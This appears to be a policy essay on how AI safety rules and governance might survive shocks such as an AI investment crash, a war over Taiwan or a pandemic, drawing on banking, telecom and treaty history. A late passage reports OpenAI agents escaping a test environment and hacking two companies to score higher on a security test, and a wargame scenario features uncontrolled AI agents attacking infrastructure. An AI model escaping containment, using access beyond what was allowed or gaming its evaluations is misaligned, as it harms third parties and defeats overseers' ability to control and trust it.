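AI governance could most easily borrow the practice of naming who can suspend a rule. In 1857 the chancellor, not the Bank of England's directors, took responsibility for suspending the limit on issuing banknotes, and he had to explain the decision to Parliament within weeks. An AI company that relaxes its own safety framework grants itself the exception, and only some companies promise to tell the public.

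End dates suit some AI rules better than others. If a regulator gave developers 60 extra days to file safety reports during a pandemic, the old deadline could return afterwards with little lasting harm. But while the Bank could withdraw its extra notes, a developer that had trained a dangerous model during a suspension would still have the model after the rule returned.

A public backstop would be harder to copy for AI. Developers could abandon precautions much as depositors withdraw money, each because it expects the others to do so. The British government could stop a bank run because the Bank of England could create notes that everyone accepted. No government can create advanced chips or proof of a foreign laboratory's caution in the same way. It could offer narrower support, such as paying for safety testing at developers short of money after a fall in AI share prices. This might also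 encourage developers to be honest about flaws in their models. A bank that did badly in the 2009 US stress tests could turn to the Treasury, but a developer that reports a serious flaw can expect mainly lost customers and delay.

The 2009 stress test took only about ten weeks because three agencies already supervised the banks and had legal access to their accounts. US state AI laws rely much more on documents that developers write themselves. But putting inspectors inside AI companies would not be enough, since SVB's supervisors saw some of its problems and did not force it to fix them in time.

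The choice of scenario matters for AI as much as for banks. AI companies' frameworks concentrate on dangers that experts already fear, such as biological weapons and automated research. A model could pass every test for these and still cause harm in some other way. The Fed will now ask for public comments on its scenarios and models each year (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Outsiders might have used such a process in 2022 to ask about rising interest rates. But banks can also use it to argue for milder scenarios and prepare for the ones they expect. This risk is greater in AI, because a developer that knows the test questions could train its model to pass them.

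## A crash in AI investment

Unlike a war or a pandemic, a crash in AI shares and debt would begin with the companies that maintain the safety frameworks. It would also leave chips plentiful and money scarce, nearly the reverse of a blockade of Taiwan. This section considers a crash in which AI shares fall by 60%, lenders refuse to finance new data centres for a year, and rents for AI chips fall by 70%. Share prices and rents both fell sharply in November 2026, but by much less.

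### Who depends on outside money

The largest data-centre operators, often called hyperscalers, used to pay for most of their AI spending out of profits. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. The Bank now expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion. That figure includes leases, guarantees and promised purchases (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026), so it measures what these companies may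 have to pay, not their losses.

Most hyperscalers could cut their AI spending and rely on their other businesses, but OpenAI has no comparable business to fall back on. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, on revenue of $35 billion, and another $40 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). It is struggling to raise $20 billion, which would cover six months of its expected 2027 cash burn. It also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

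Anthropic is in a much stronger position than OpenAI. Its operating loss last quarter was $567 million, compared with about $13.5 billion at OpenAI. Anthropic reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, and in November it sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion.

The weakest companies are probably the neoclouds, which borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. CoreWeave, one of the largest, owed $35.6 billion at the end of June. The bonds it issued that month at a yield of 9.675% yielded about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). By late November its notes due in 2031 yielded around 18%. At that rate, each new $1 billion of debt would cost $180 million a year in interest, up from $97 million in June. Analysts still see other ways for CoreWeave to raise money, as Burns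 (2026) reports in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*.

### How a crash could start

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 deals in which richer companies, led by hyperscalers, put about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt into weaker AI firms. In return, the investors secured promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026). Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer that promises to rent $40 billion of computing from it. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses both its investment and its customer, a danger the IMF calls "wrong-way risk".

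Disappointing revenue at one large developer could start a crash. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027. If revenue only doubled, OpenAI would be $35 billion short, and its cash burn would rise from $40 billion to $75 billion unless it cut costs. Computing is the obvious place to cut, with a reported long-term bill of $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Cloud companies would then lose orders, their lenders would ask for higher interest, and they would buy fewer chips from Nvidia, whose own investments in AI companies would be falling in value. Investors have had some warning. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says that in October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

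Nvidia's shares fell 26% in the first 28 days of November, although its latest quarterly revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026)). Companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week, then regained part of it. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's best chips fell by 30 to 40% within weeks, according to a Chinese financial news report, 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had cut its rents for small clusters, said that prices for large training clusters were still rising.

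Regulators did not regard this as a crash. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said on 19 November that she saw no "major correction" but expected "perhaps a little bit more" of a correction (EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise* (2026)). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little spillover to other markets, but it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". A war could also set off a crash. The IMF has warned that prolonged fighting in the Middle East could significantly slow AI investment, according to The New Arab.

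### Safety teams in the cuts of 2022 and 2023

Technology companies have cut safety staff in a downturn before. Share prices fell in 2022, and companies that had hired freely during the pandemic began large layoffs. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team that September. Musk bought Twitter in October, in a deal that left the company with about $13 billion of debt, and dismissed roughly half its staff within days. The cuts removed nearly all of a group that studied bias in Twitter's algorithms. Australia's online safety regulator later found that the number of engineers working on trust and safety had fallen from 279 to 55 by May 2023. In March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs, Microsoft dismissed the remaining members of an AI ethics team that once had about 30 people, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI.

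Twitter was short of money, but Microsoft was earning more than $16 billion a quarter and had just agreed to invest billions more in OpenAI. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that a Microsoft executive had told the ethics team about pressure from senior leaders to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Managers can therefore use general layoffs to remove people who slow down releases, even when the company can afford to keep them.

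These teams mostly reviewed products or moderated posts, and few laws required their work. The people who test frontier models for dangerous capabilities are better protected because their results go into documents that California already requires and New York soon will. But neither state sets a minimum number of testers. A developer could publish the same reports with a third of the staff, and the framework would weaken without any change to its text.

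Safety teams can also run short of resources during a boom. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders resigned, and former members complained that they had struggled to get the computing power. Investors were eager to fund OpenAI at the time, so competition for chips and attention was enough to weaken the commitment.

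In a crash, a delay would do much more harm to a company that was running out of cash. Anthropic announced its six-week postponement on 30 November, ten days after it closed its share sale. For a developer with enough cash for six months, the same postponement would use up almost a quarter of the time it had left to find customers or investors. Cheaper chips would help a little, since safety tests and monitoring would cost less to run, but the developer would still have to pay the testers.

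### The loss of FTX's grants

Much AI safety research takes place outside the large companies and depends on donations. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund with the aim of giving away at least $100 million that year. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX went bankrupt the next day.

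Researchers who had left jobs or hired people because they were promised a grant had no income. Groups that had already received their money might have to return it, because a bankruptcy estate can try to recover past payments. The Alignment Research Center decided to return $1.25 million, and FTX's estate investigated $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, offered to consider funding some of the projects that had lost grants, but it also paused most new commitments in this area while it reassessed how much money was available.

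Anthropic came through FTX's collapse much better. FTX had bought about $500 million of Anthropic's shares earlier in 2022, so Anthropic already had the cash. But the bankruptcy put part of a frontier developer up for sale, and FTX's creditors mainly wanted a high price. The estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. A sovereign fund from Abu Dhabi was the largest buyer in the first round, and CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds.

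The field recovered from the loss of FTX's funding partly because AI investment soon boomed. A crash in AI investment would be harder to recover from, since many donors hold technology shares. Anthropic's co-founders, for example, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, most of which is presumably in Anthropic. If a donor planned to give away 2% of a $10 billion holding each year, a 60% fall in the shares would cut the annual gift from $200 million to $80 million. Outside safety researchers would then lose funding just as companies were cutting their own safety teams.

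### Cheap chips after a bust

American telecom companies invested hundreds of billions of dollars after 1996, much of it borrowed, because they expected internet traffic to grow far faster than it did. Equipment makers lent money to their own customers. Lucent, the largest in America, had promised its customers about $8 billion in financing by late 2000. When the money ran out, dozens of companies went bankrupt and bandwidth prices collapsed. By common estimates, only about 5% of the new fibre was in use.

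New owners bought the networks for a small fraction of what they had cost. The Indian company VSNL agreed in 2004 to pay $130 million for an undersea network that had cost Tyco more than $2 billion. Global Crossing, which went bankrupt in January 2002, agreed to sell a majority stake to companies from Hong Kong and Singapore for $250 million. American officials worried about the Hong Kong company's ties to China, and the company withdrew in 2003. The Singaporean company bought the whole stake after accepting a security agreement that gave American directors oversight of sensitive matters.

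Something similar could happen to data centres. If CoreWeave or a smaller neocloud failed, its lenders would want to sell the chips quickly, and some of the highest bids might come from Chinese companies or their intermediaries. Export rules would still apply in bankruptcy, so a buyer in China would need a licence, and the US government can block foreign takeovers of American companies on security grounds. Enforcement would be hardest abroad. A liquidator in Malaysia selling 5,000 used chips would not need to buy from Nvidia in future, so the November 2026 rule's threat to cut off new supplies would be less of a deterrent.

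In a crash, lobbying would probably weaken the export controls on chips more than smuggling would. Chipmakers could argue that the government was destroying demand just as American companies needed it, and pension funds holding their shares and bonds might support them. They would be right about the lost sales. According to 财联社, the controls have already added to the surplus by leaving chips in the United States that would have served Chinese customers elsewhere. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the controls to free up computing power for American developers in the short term.

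In a glut, Nvidia could easily certify that selling H200 chips to China would not delay American orders, as the licensing terms require. But the terms also cap shipments to China in proportion to American sales, so if American orders halved, the cap would halve too, unless officials counted past sales. Nvidia would therefore have a strong reason to ask for a new rule.

Cheap chips would also let more companies train powerful models. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do about 2.2 × 10^15 operations a second, and developers get around 40% of that in training. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a run of that size would need about 32 million chip-hours. It would cost about $350 million at $11 an hour, roughly what SpaceX now charges for small clusters, and just over $100 million after a 70% fall in rents. More start-ups could then afford such a run while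 earning less than the $500 million a year at which the law's main duties begin.

Fibre cable laid in 2000 was still useful twenty years later, but AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear. A glut of chips would therefore weaken the controls most in the first year or two, when officials would have had the least time to adapt.

### Talks between governments

A crash could make it easier for the United States and China to reach an agreement. Leaders would hear fewer predictions that a rival was months away from a decisive lead, and companies that could not afford giant data centres would lose little by accepting a limit on their size. In 1922, the naval powers accepted limits on their fleets partly because they could not afford larger ones.

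The effect of a crash on AI governance would depend on whether it hit both the United States and China. American developers rely on private investors, while the Chinese government could keep paying for a few national projects through a slump. Officials in Washington might then worry more about losing the race. They might also offer China more chips in exchange for something unrelated to safety, such as rare earths, because the sales would help American companies.

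Officials would also have less time for AI governance. Bessent, who proposed the AI incident channel, would be managing the financial crisis at the Treasury. The Bank of England notes that rising public debt is already reducing governments' capacity to respond to future shocks, so AI testing institutes would be competing with banks and the unemployed for money. The institutes would find it easier to hire, though, because many skilled people would be looking for work and a government salary would compare better with company shares that had lost most of their value.

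### Rescue and its conditions

A company that needs public money to survive will accept terms it would otherwise refuse, so a rescue might be the best opportunity for governments to demand stronger safeguards. Judging by past rescues, though, governments often ask for something else.

| Case | What the government provided | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Nine large US banks, October 2008 | $125 billion of capital | Preferred shares, and limits on dividends, buybacks and executive pay |
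| General Motors, 2008–2009 | Loans, then more financing during its bankruptcy | About 61% of the new company's shares, a new chief executive and a restructuring plan that officials had to approve |
| Intel, August 2025 | $8.9 billion, from grants already awarded but not yet paid | A stake of about 10%, without a seat on the board |

On 13 October 2008 the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, called in the heads of nine banks and asked them to accept government capital that day. The short list of terms did not require the banks to lend more or take fewer risks, and Congress added stricter limits on bonuses only in February 2009. Ten large institutions repaid $68 billion that June, largely to escape the restrictions. New safety rules for banks came from separate legislation a year later.

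The government got more from General Motors because it paid in stages and officials could check progress before each payment. It lent the company money in December 2008, rejected its recovery plan in March 2009, forced out the chief executive, and gave the company 60 days to produce a better plan.

Intel had lost almost $19 billion in 2024, although it was not about to fail. The government became one of its largest shareholders but promised to vote with the board on most matters. It also gave up its right to share profits or reclaim money under the earlier grants, and so lost some of its control over how Intel used public funds.

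In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could help finance chips, then withdrew the remark within hours. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI," and argued that if one developer failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want guarantees for its data centres. But the previous month, OpenAI had asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers, which would also have reduced its costs at public expense.

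Sacks had a strong argument against a backstop. A guarantee encourages companies to borrow more, and the United States has several frontier developers, so no single one is essential. Supporters of a backstop can answer that the circular deals tie these companies together, so several might fail at once. A disorderly bankruptcy could also leave unpaid staff guarding a dangerous model's weights. Officials could address that last risk more cheaply by paying for security during the bankruptcy without rescuing the shareholders.

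If a rescue did happen, safety conditions would be useful if an outsider could check them, whereas a promise to "prioritise safety" would achieve little. A developer might have to reserve a fixed share of its computing for safety work, admit independent evaluators, and obtain consent before selling or publishing model weights. The government could release money in stages, as it did with General Motors, and keep the conditions in force after the developer had repaid.

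Even good conditions on government aid would bind only the companies that needed it. Google could decline the money and its terms, but OpenAI probably could not. In 2008 Paulson avoided this problem by pressing strong and weak banks to accept government capital together, but that capital was cheap and came with few demands.

Officials could also use a rescue to remove safeguards. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 because it had other income. A developer that relied on the Treasury to pay its staff would find it much harder to refuse. As a shareholder, the government would also gain when the company sold more, including to buyers restricted by the government's export rules.

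### Would a crash buy time?

People who expect a crash to help safety argue that AI is advancing so fast mainly because of money. If lenders stopped financing data centres, the computing power used in frontier training runs could not keep growing fivefold a year. Testers and legislators would gain time, as they would in a blockade of Taiwan. Investors who had lost money might also reward steady profits over bold promises.

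The opposing argument is that a slump changes who is in charge and what they will risk. A developer close to bankruptcy may release a model early because it would otherwise have to close. The strongest companies would buy the failed ones, and governments would fund some of the rest. Safety researchers would have more time but less money, since companies, donors and public institutes would all cut their budgets.

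Falling costs weaken the hope of a long pause. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This mainly shows that people could keep using today's abilities on much smaller budgets. It is weaker evidence about the cost of training a better model, and a crash would reduce the research and new chips that produced some of the savings.

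Progress could continue at a slower pace, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a developer halves its training budget, the price of renting computing power falls by 40%, and better methods triple what each unit of computing achieves in a year. The budget would buy 83% as much computing as before (0.5 divided by 0.6), and the better methods would raise its effective amount to 2.5 times the previous year's. In a normal year, computing would grow fivefold and methods would improve threefold, giving a factor of 15. The developer would still train a stronger model, but at the slower rate it would need almost three years to make the progress it used to make in one. The slowdown would be greater if researchers had too few chips to find better methods.

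The telecom bust partly supports both sides. Internet traffic kept roughly doubling each year while the companies that carried it went bankrupt, and cheap bandwidth later helped firms such as YouTube and Netflix grow. But equipment makers cut research heavily, and Lucent's Bell Labs never regained its former importance. By analogy, use of AI would probably keep spreading through a crash while work on the most expensive new models slowed.

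Measurements that would help show which side is right about safety include the share of staff and computing power that developers give to it, and the time between finishing a model and releasing it. The share matters more than the total because every budget would shrink. If OpenAI shortened its release time as its cash ran down and Anthropic did not shorten its own, financial pressure would be a likely cause, though the two companies also differ in other ways. Few developers publish these figures regularly, so outsiders would have little baseline for comparison if a crash came.

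## Preparing AI rules for shocks

A blockade, a pandemic or a financial crash could also give governments a chance to write stronger AI rules. Some researchers think binding international limits on AI will come only after a crisis, while others expect a crisis mainly to strengthen security agencies and large companies. Both groups think the outcome depends heavily on who has prepared.

### Do crises build rules or break them?

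In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that governments may accept binding limits on AI only when doing nothing is worse for them than cooperating, and that a crisis could create that situation. The opportunity would be short, because attention moves on and opponents regroup. They therefore recommend that governments prepare treaty texts, expert bodies with recognised authority and private lines of communication in advance. They call this approach "explicitly second-best" to agreeing without a crisis.

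The paper compares three past crises. In 2007–08 banks failed in all the major economies at once, experts understood how the failures spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. New international bank rules followed. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, because no international body was responsible for dealing with them. COVID-19 did far more harm than WannaCry but led to even less change, partly because the WHO was too weak to coordinate governments that were blaming one another.

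Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most, and legislators loosened many of the post-2008 bank rules within ten years. The evidence that preparation helps is somewhat better. Governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents only five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, partly because they could already negotiate through the IAEA. Wilkinson and colleagues also cite an American-led draft on phasing down a group of refrigerant gases, which was ready years before governments agreed to it in Kigali in 2016. No sudden crisis led to the Kigali agreement, though, so it is better evidence for having a text ready than for waiting for a disaster.

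The opposing view is that a crisis gives power to whoever is already organised, often for security purposes. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the US government grew in each national emergency and shrank afterwards, but not to its old size. American employers, for example, still deduct income tax from wages under a system that Congress introduced in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War.

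Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks. Officials had asked for many of its surveillance powers years earlier. Sixteen of those powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until 2020. Proposals prepared before the attacks became law, as Wilkinson and colleagues would expect, but they served security agencies. In a war, the Pentagon could press more AI companies to accept its existing "any lawful use" clause. Supporters of an AI treaty also have drafts, but no government has adopted one.

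Wilkinson and colleagues write mainly about crises that AI causes, and their argument applies poorly to shocks from outside AI. They expect lasting rules to follow when a crisis harms all the major powers equally and its cause is plain. A war over Taiwan would set the two main AI powers against each other, and a crash in AI shares would probably hurt American developers more than Chinese state projects. A natural pandemic would harm every country, but nobody would think AI was the cause, so any new legal powers would go to health agencies.

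A bill drafted in advance can become law even in an unrelated emergency. In March 2020 Congress used its main COVID-19 relief law to overhaul the regulation of non-prescription medicines, a reform it had been working on for years that had little to do with the virus. A bill on AI testing could pass the same way. But this route works only within one legislature, and companies that want weaker rules could use it too.

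An accident at OpenAI has already provided a small test of how AI companies and their employees respond to a shock. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two companies, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a security test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Within days of the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

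By the end of November there was still no binding treaty or general federal law, only a voluntary accord, an incident channel with China and more proposals. Even these were not entirely due to the breach, since Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause in June. A disaster that killed people might have a much larger effect.

### The price of a temporary way out

Rules also need to survive shocks that don't make people want new ones. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Rosendorff and Milner use game theory to explain why an agreement may last longer if it has an escape clause, which lets members suspend the agreement if they accept a penalty.

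In their model, two governments have agreed to keep trade barriers low. Each would gain for a while by raising its own barriers, but both lose if both do it. Every year an unpredictable shock, such as a surge of imports, changes how hard domestic industries press for protection. Each government can then keep its promise, suspend it for that year by accepting the agreed penalty, or break it without accepting the penalty. If it does the last, the other government stops cooperating for good.

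Suppose a government values the agreement's future at 40 points, and not following the rule for a year would gain it 15 points in a minor crisis and 60 in a severe one. If it complies, it keeps the 40. If it suspends the rule and accepts the penalty for doing so, it keeps the 40 and adds the year's gain minus the penalty. If it breaks the rule without accepting the penalty, it gets the year's gain but loses the 40.

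| Price of suspension | Minor crisis (gain of 15) | Severe crisis (gain of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Suspends | Suspends |
| 25 points | Complies | Suspends |
| 50 points | Complies | Leaves for good |

If suspending the rule loses the government 5 points, it will suspend the rule whenever it is inconvenient. If suspending loses it 50 points, the government would end up with 50 in a severe crisis (60 − 50 + 40), compared with 60 if it left the agreement. The loss therefore has to be more than 15 points, so that minor crises don't justify suspension, and less than 40, the value of staying in. The example treats the 40 as fixed, but in the full model it falls if both governments suspend the agreement often.

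World trade rules offer some support for the theory. Governments that used the main escape clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had to compensate the exporters they hurt or accept retaliation. They invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the less burdensome rules against "dumping", the sale of imports at unfairly low prices, more than 2,000 times between 1970 and about 1994. In the 1990s members made the main clause less burdensome by barring retaliation for the first three years of a measure taken under it, hoping that governments would use it instead of the alternatives.

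A country that suspended an AI agreement might, for example, have to admit extra monitors and switch off a tenth of its declared chips for a year after returning. The international body doesn't need a police force to enforce such obligations. Governments accept them openly to show that they intend to return, and the body only has to confirm to the other members that the obligations have been met.

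Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties often lack escape clauses. They suggest that leaders face fewer sudden demands from voters and industries over weapons than over trade. AI resembles both weapons and traded goods, because it has military uses and large companies sell it to the public.

A war between the members would be harder to fit into the model. The model's shocks come from domestic politics, whereas a war would also reduce what each side expects from future cooperation. If that value fell from 40 points to 10, a price of 25 would be too high, and both governments would leave even over the minor gain of 15. An agreement could therefore collapse in a war even if its price was low enough to hold it together in a pandemic.

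The theory also assumes that a suspension can be undone. Members can remove a tariff, but an AI model trained during a suspension would still exist afterwards. An AI agreement could deal with this by limiting what a suspension allows. For example, it might let members use existing models in ways it normally forbids, while keeping the ban on larger training runs.

### Devices to put in place beforehand

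An end date restores a rule unless somebody acts to prevent it. The American leverage ratio was restored this way in 2021, but Congress overrode most of the end dates in the Patriot Act. Legislators might have been blamed for the next attack if they had let a surveillance power end, and officials could face similar blame for ending access to a popular medical model. An end date is more likely to hold if an extension requires fresh evidence and a public vote, and if users know from the start that they may have to stop.

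Agreeing on a trigger in advance helps avoid an argument about whether an emergency has begun. The trigger should be a fact that both sides can see and neither can easily invent, such as a WHO declaration of a pandemic emergency, or two weeks without a container ship reaching Taiwan's main port. But simple triggers will sometimes misfire. One remedy is to attach only small, reversible steps to the trigger, such as an emergency meeting and daily exchanges of data, and let named officials decide on suspension.

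Verification without site visits would matter most in a pandemic. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend investment in chips that "call home" to report where and how their owners use them. If every chip in a declared data centre sent a coded message each hour, a treaty body could keep counting the messages after borders closed. But if 20,000 chips stopped sending, the owner might be cheating or the site might have lost power. The parties would need to agree beforehand how long an interruption may last and who may investigate it. They would still depend on the host's consent, as the IAEA found in June 2022 when Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras.

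A duty written into law takes longer to abandon, because a legislature has to repeal it in public, while a company's board can rewrite a policy in a day. A legal duty could also help a company resist its own government. Anthropic had to tell the Pentagon that company policy ruled out two uses of Claude, and a statute banning those uses would have been a much stronger answer. State law would not be enough, because California's act does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract.

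Several governments have AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. Wilkinson and colleagues want these institutes to have formal duties in a crisis and secure funding. They also want governments to prepare emergency powers that take effect in defined conditions and are subject to scrutiny by courts. After a shock from outside AI, the institutes' most useful duty might be to continue their ordinary work of testing new models while the rest of the government is busy. They would need staff whom a health or defence ministry couldn't borrow. Higgs's argument is a reason for caution about the emergency powers, and about giving any of them to the institutes. Britain has already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and a body with a security mission might be reluctant to give up powers after a war.

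### What crisis exercises have found

Officials can look for gaps in such plans by rehearsing them. RAND, an American research organisation, has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. A typical exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people play the US president's senior security advisers. They hear about a crisis, discuss what to recommend, and then learn how the crisis has developed.

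*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players didn't know who was responsible. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was an AI agent acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agent spread. They thought doing both would be very difficult.

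A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. All four groups of players wanted a back channel to China, which they would have needed to set up beforehand. They also looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These measures would be especially useful in a blockade, when officials would be inclined to blame China for any attack.

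Other exercises in the series exposed disagreements that better information might not settle. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), also in *Infinite Potential*, report on six runs of an exercise in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year. AGI is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who worried more about the technology itself were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

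For another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Participants disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or focus on people who might misuse them. Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be just as useful against a natural virus.

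*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a model that the players' own government had funded, so acting against its developer meant admitting a failure. Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating whether they faced one instead of responding. They found that they needed international cooperation but that negotiations were too slow. In the second half, a rival released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, and pressuring the original developer no longer helped.

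Intelligence Rising is a longer-running game about competition to build advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played over four years. Players often reached international agreements but repeatedly struggled to keep them intact, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game. The findings come from experienced facilitators' recollections, so they are more useful for suggesting ideas than for estimating how often agreements fail.

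Exercises can reveal missing plans and incompatible assumptions, but they can't predict what leaders would do, because the players aren't accountable to voters or responsible for soldiers, and the designers choose the facts. These four RAND scenarios also all begin with AI, so a useful addition would be an exercise set on day 40 of a Taiwan blockade. Teams would play a developer's board, American export officials, an allied government and Beijing. Each would have the real text of its rules and decide whether to keep, suspend or abandon them.

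### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its researchers don't believe developers are on track to make such systems safe in time. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips at a declared, monitored site.

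The ban's limit is far below current practice, since the run for Grok 4 used about 500 times as many operations. The ban would also leave very little time to respond to a violation, because a data centre as large as New Carlisle could reach the limit in about an hour (700,000 H100s × 10^15 operations a second × 40% × 3,600 seconds). Inspections every three months would be useless there, so monitoring would have to be continuous or the coalition would have to disable most of the chips.

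A pandemic would do little harm to the treaty if remote monitoring worked. A financial crash would make the treaty easier to sign, because companies would give up less by accepting it, but cheap second-hand chips would be harder to track, since sixteen H100s fit into two ordinary servers. A war over Taiwan would be the hardest test, because the coalition's two leaders would be enemies and each would fear that the other had started training.

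MIRI's supporters can reasonably answer that if both governments believed superintelligence would kill the winner of a race along with everyone else, neither would expect to gain by breaking the treaty, even in a war. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the temptation to break it would be close to zero. The treaty's survival would then depend mostly on whether leaders still believed the warning during the war. RAND's exercise on the Chinese AGI programme suggests that American officials might disagree about whether to believe it.

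### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more flexible approach in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly well-intentioned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

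Such limits need a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from the evaluation group METR who thinks perplexity is a better basis for pacing than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

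Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw serious problems with using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Developers could also manipulate their perplexity figures, and a limit would push them to focus more on reinforcement learning.

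Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress such a limit would miss. It found that among models with public weights, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones did overall. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a year's progress would take about two years under a fixed limit, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 2.9 years. Companies might find faster ways around a limit once they had a reason to look for them.

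The proposal would work well in a pandemic, since an outside evaluator could measure perplexity remotely by running the model on secret text. It would work less well in a financial crash. Pachocki suggested that each company adopt the common limits for itself, and a company with six months of cash left might drop a limit that kept its next product off the market.

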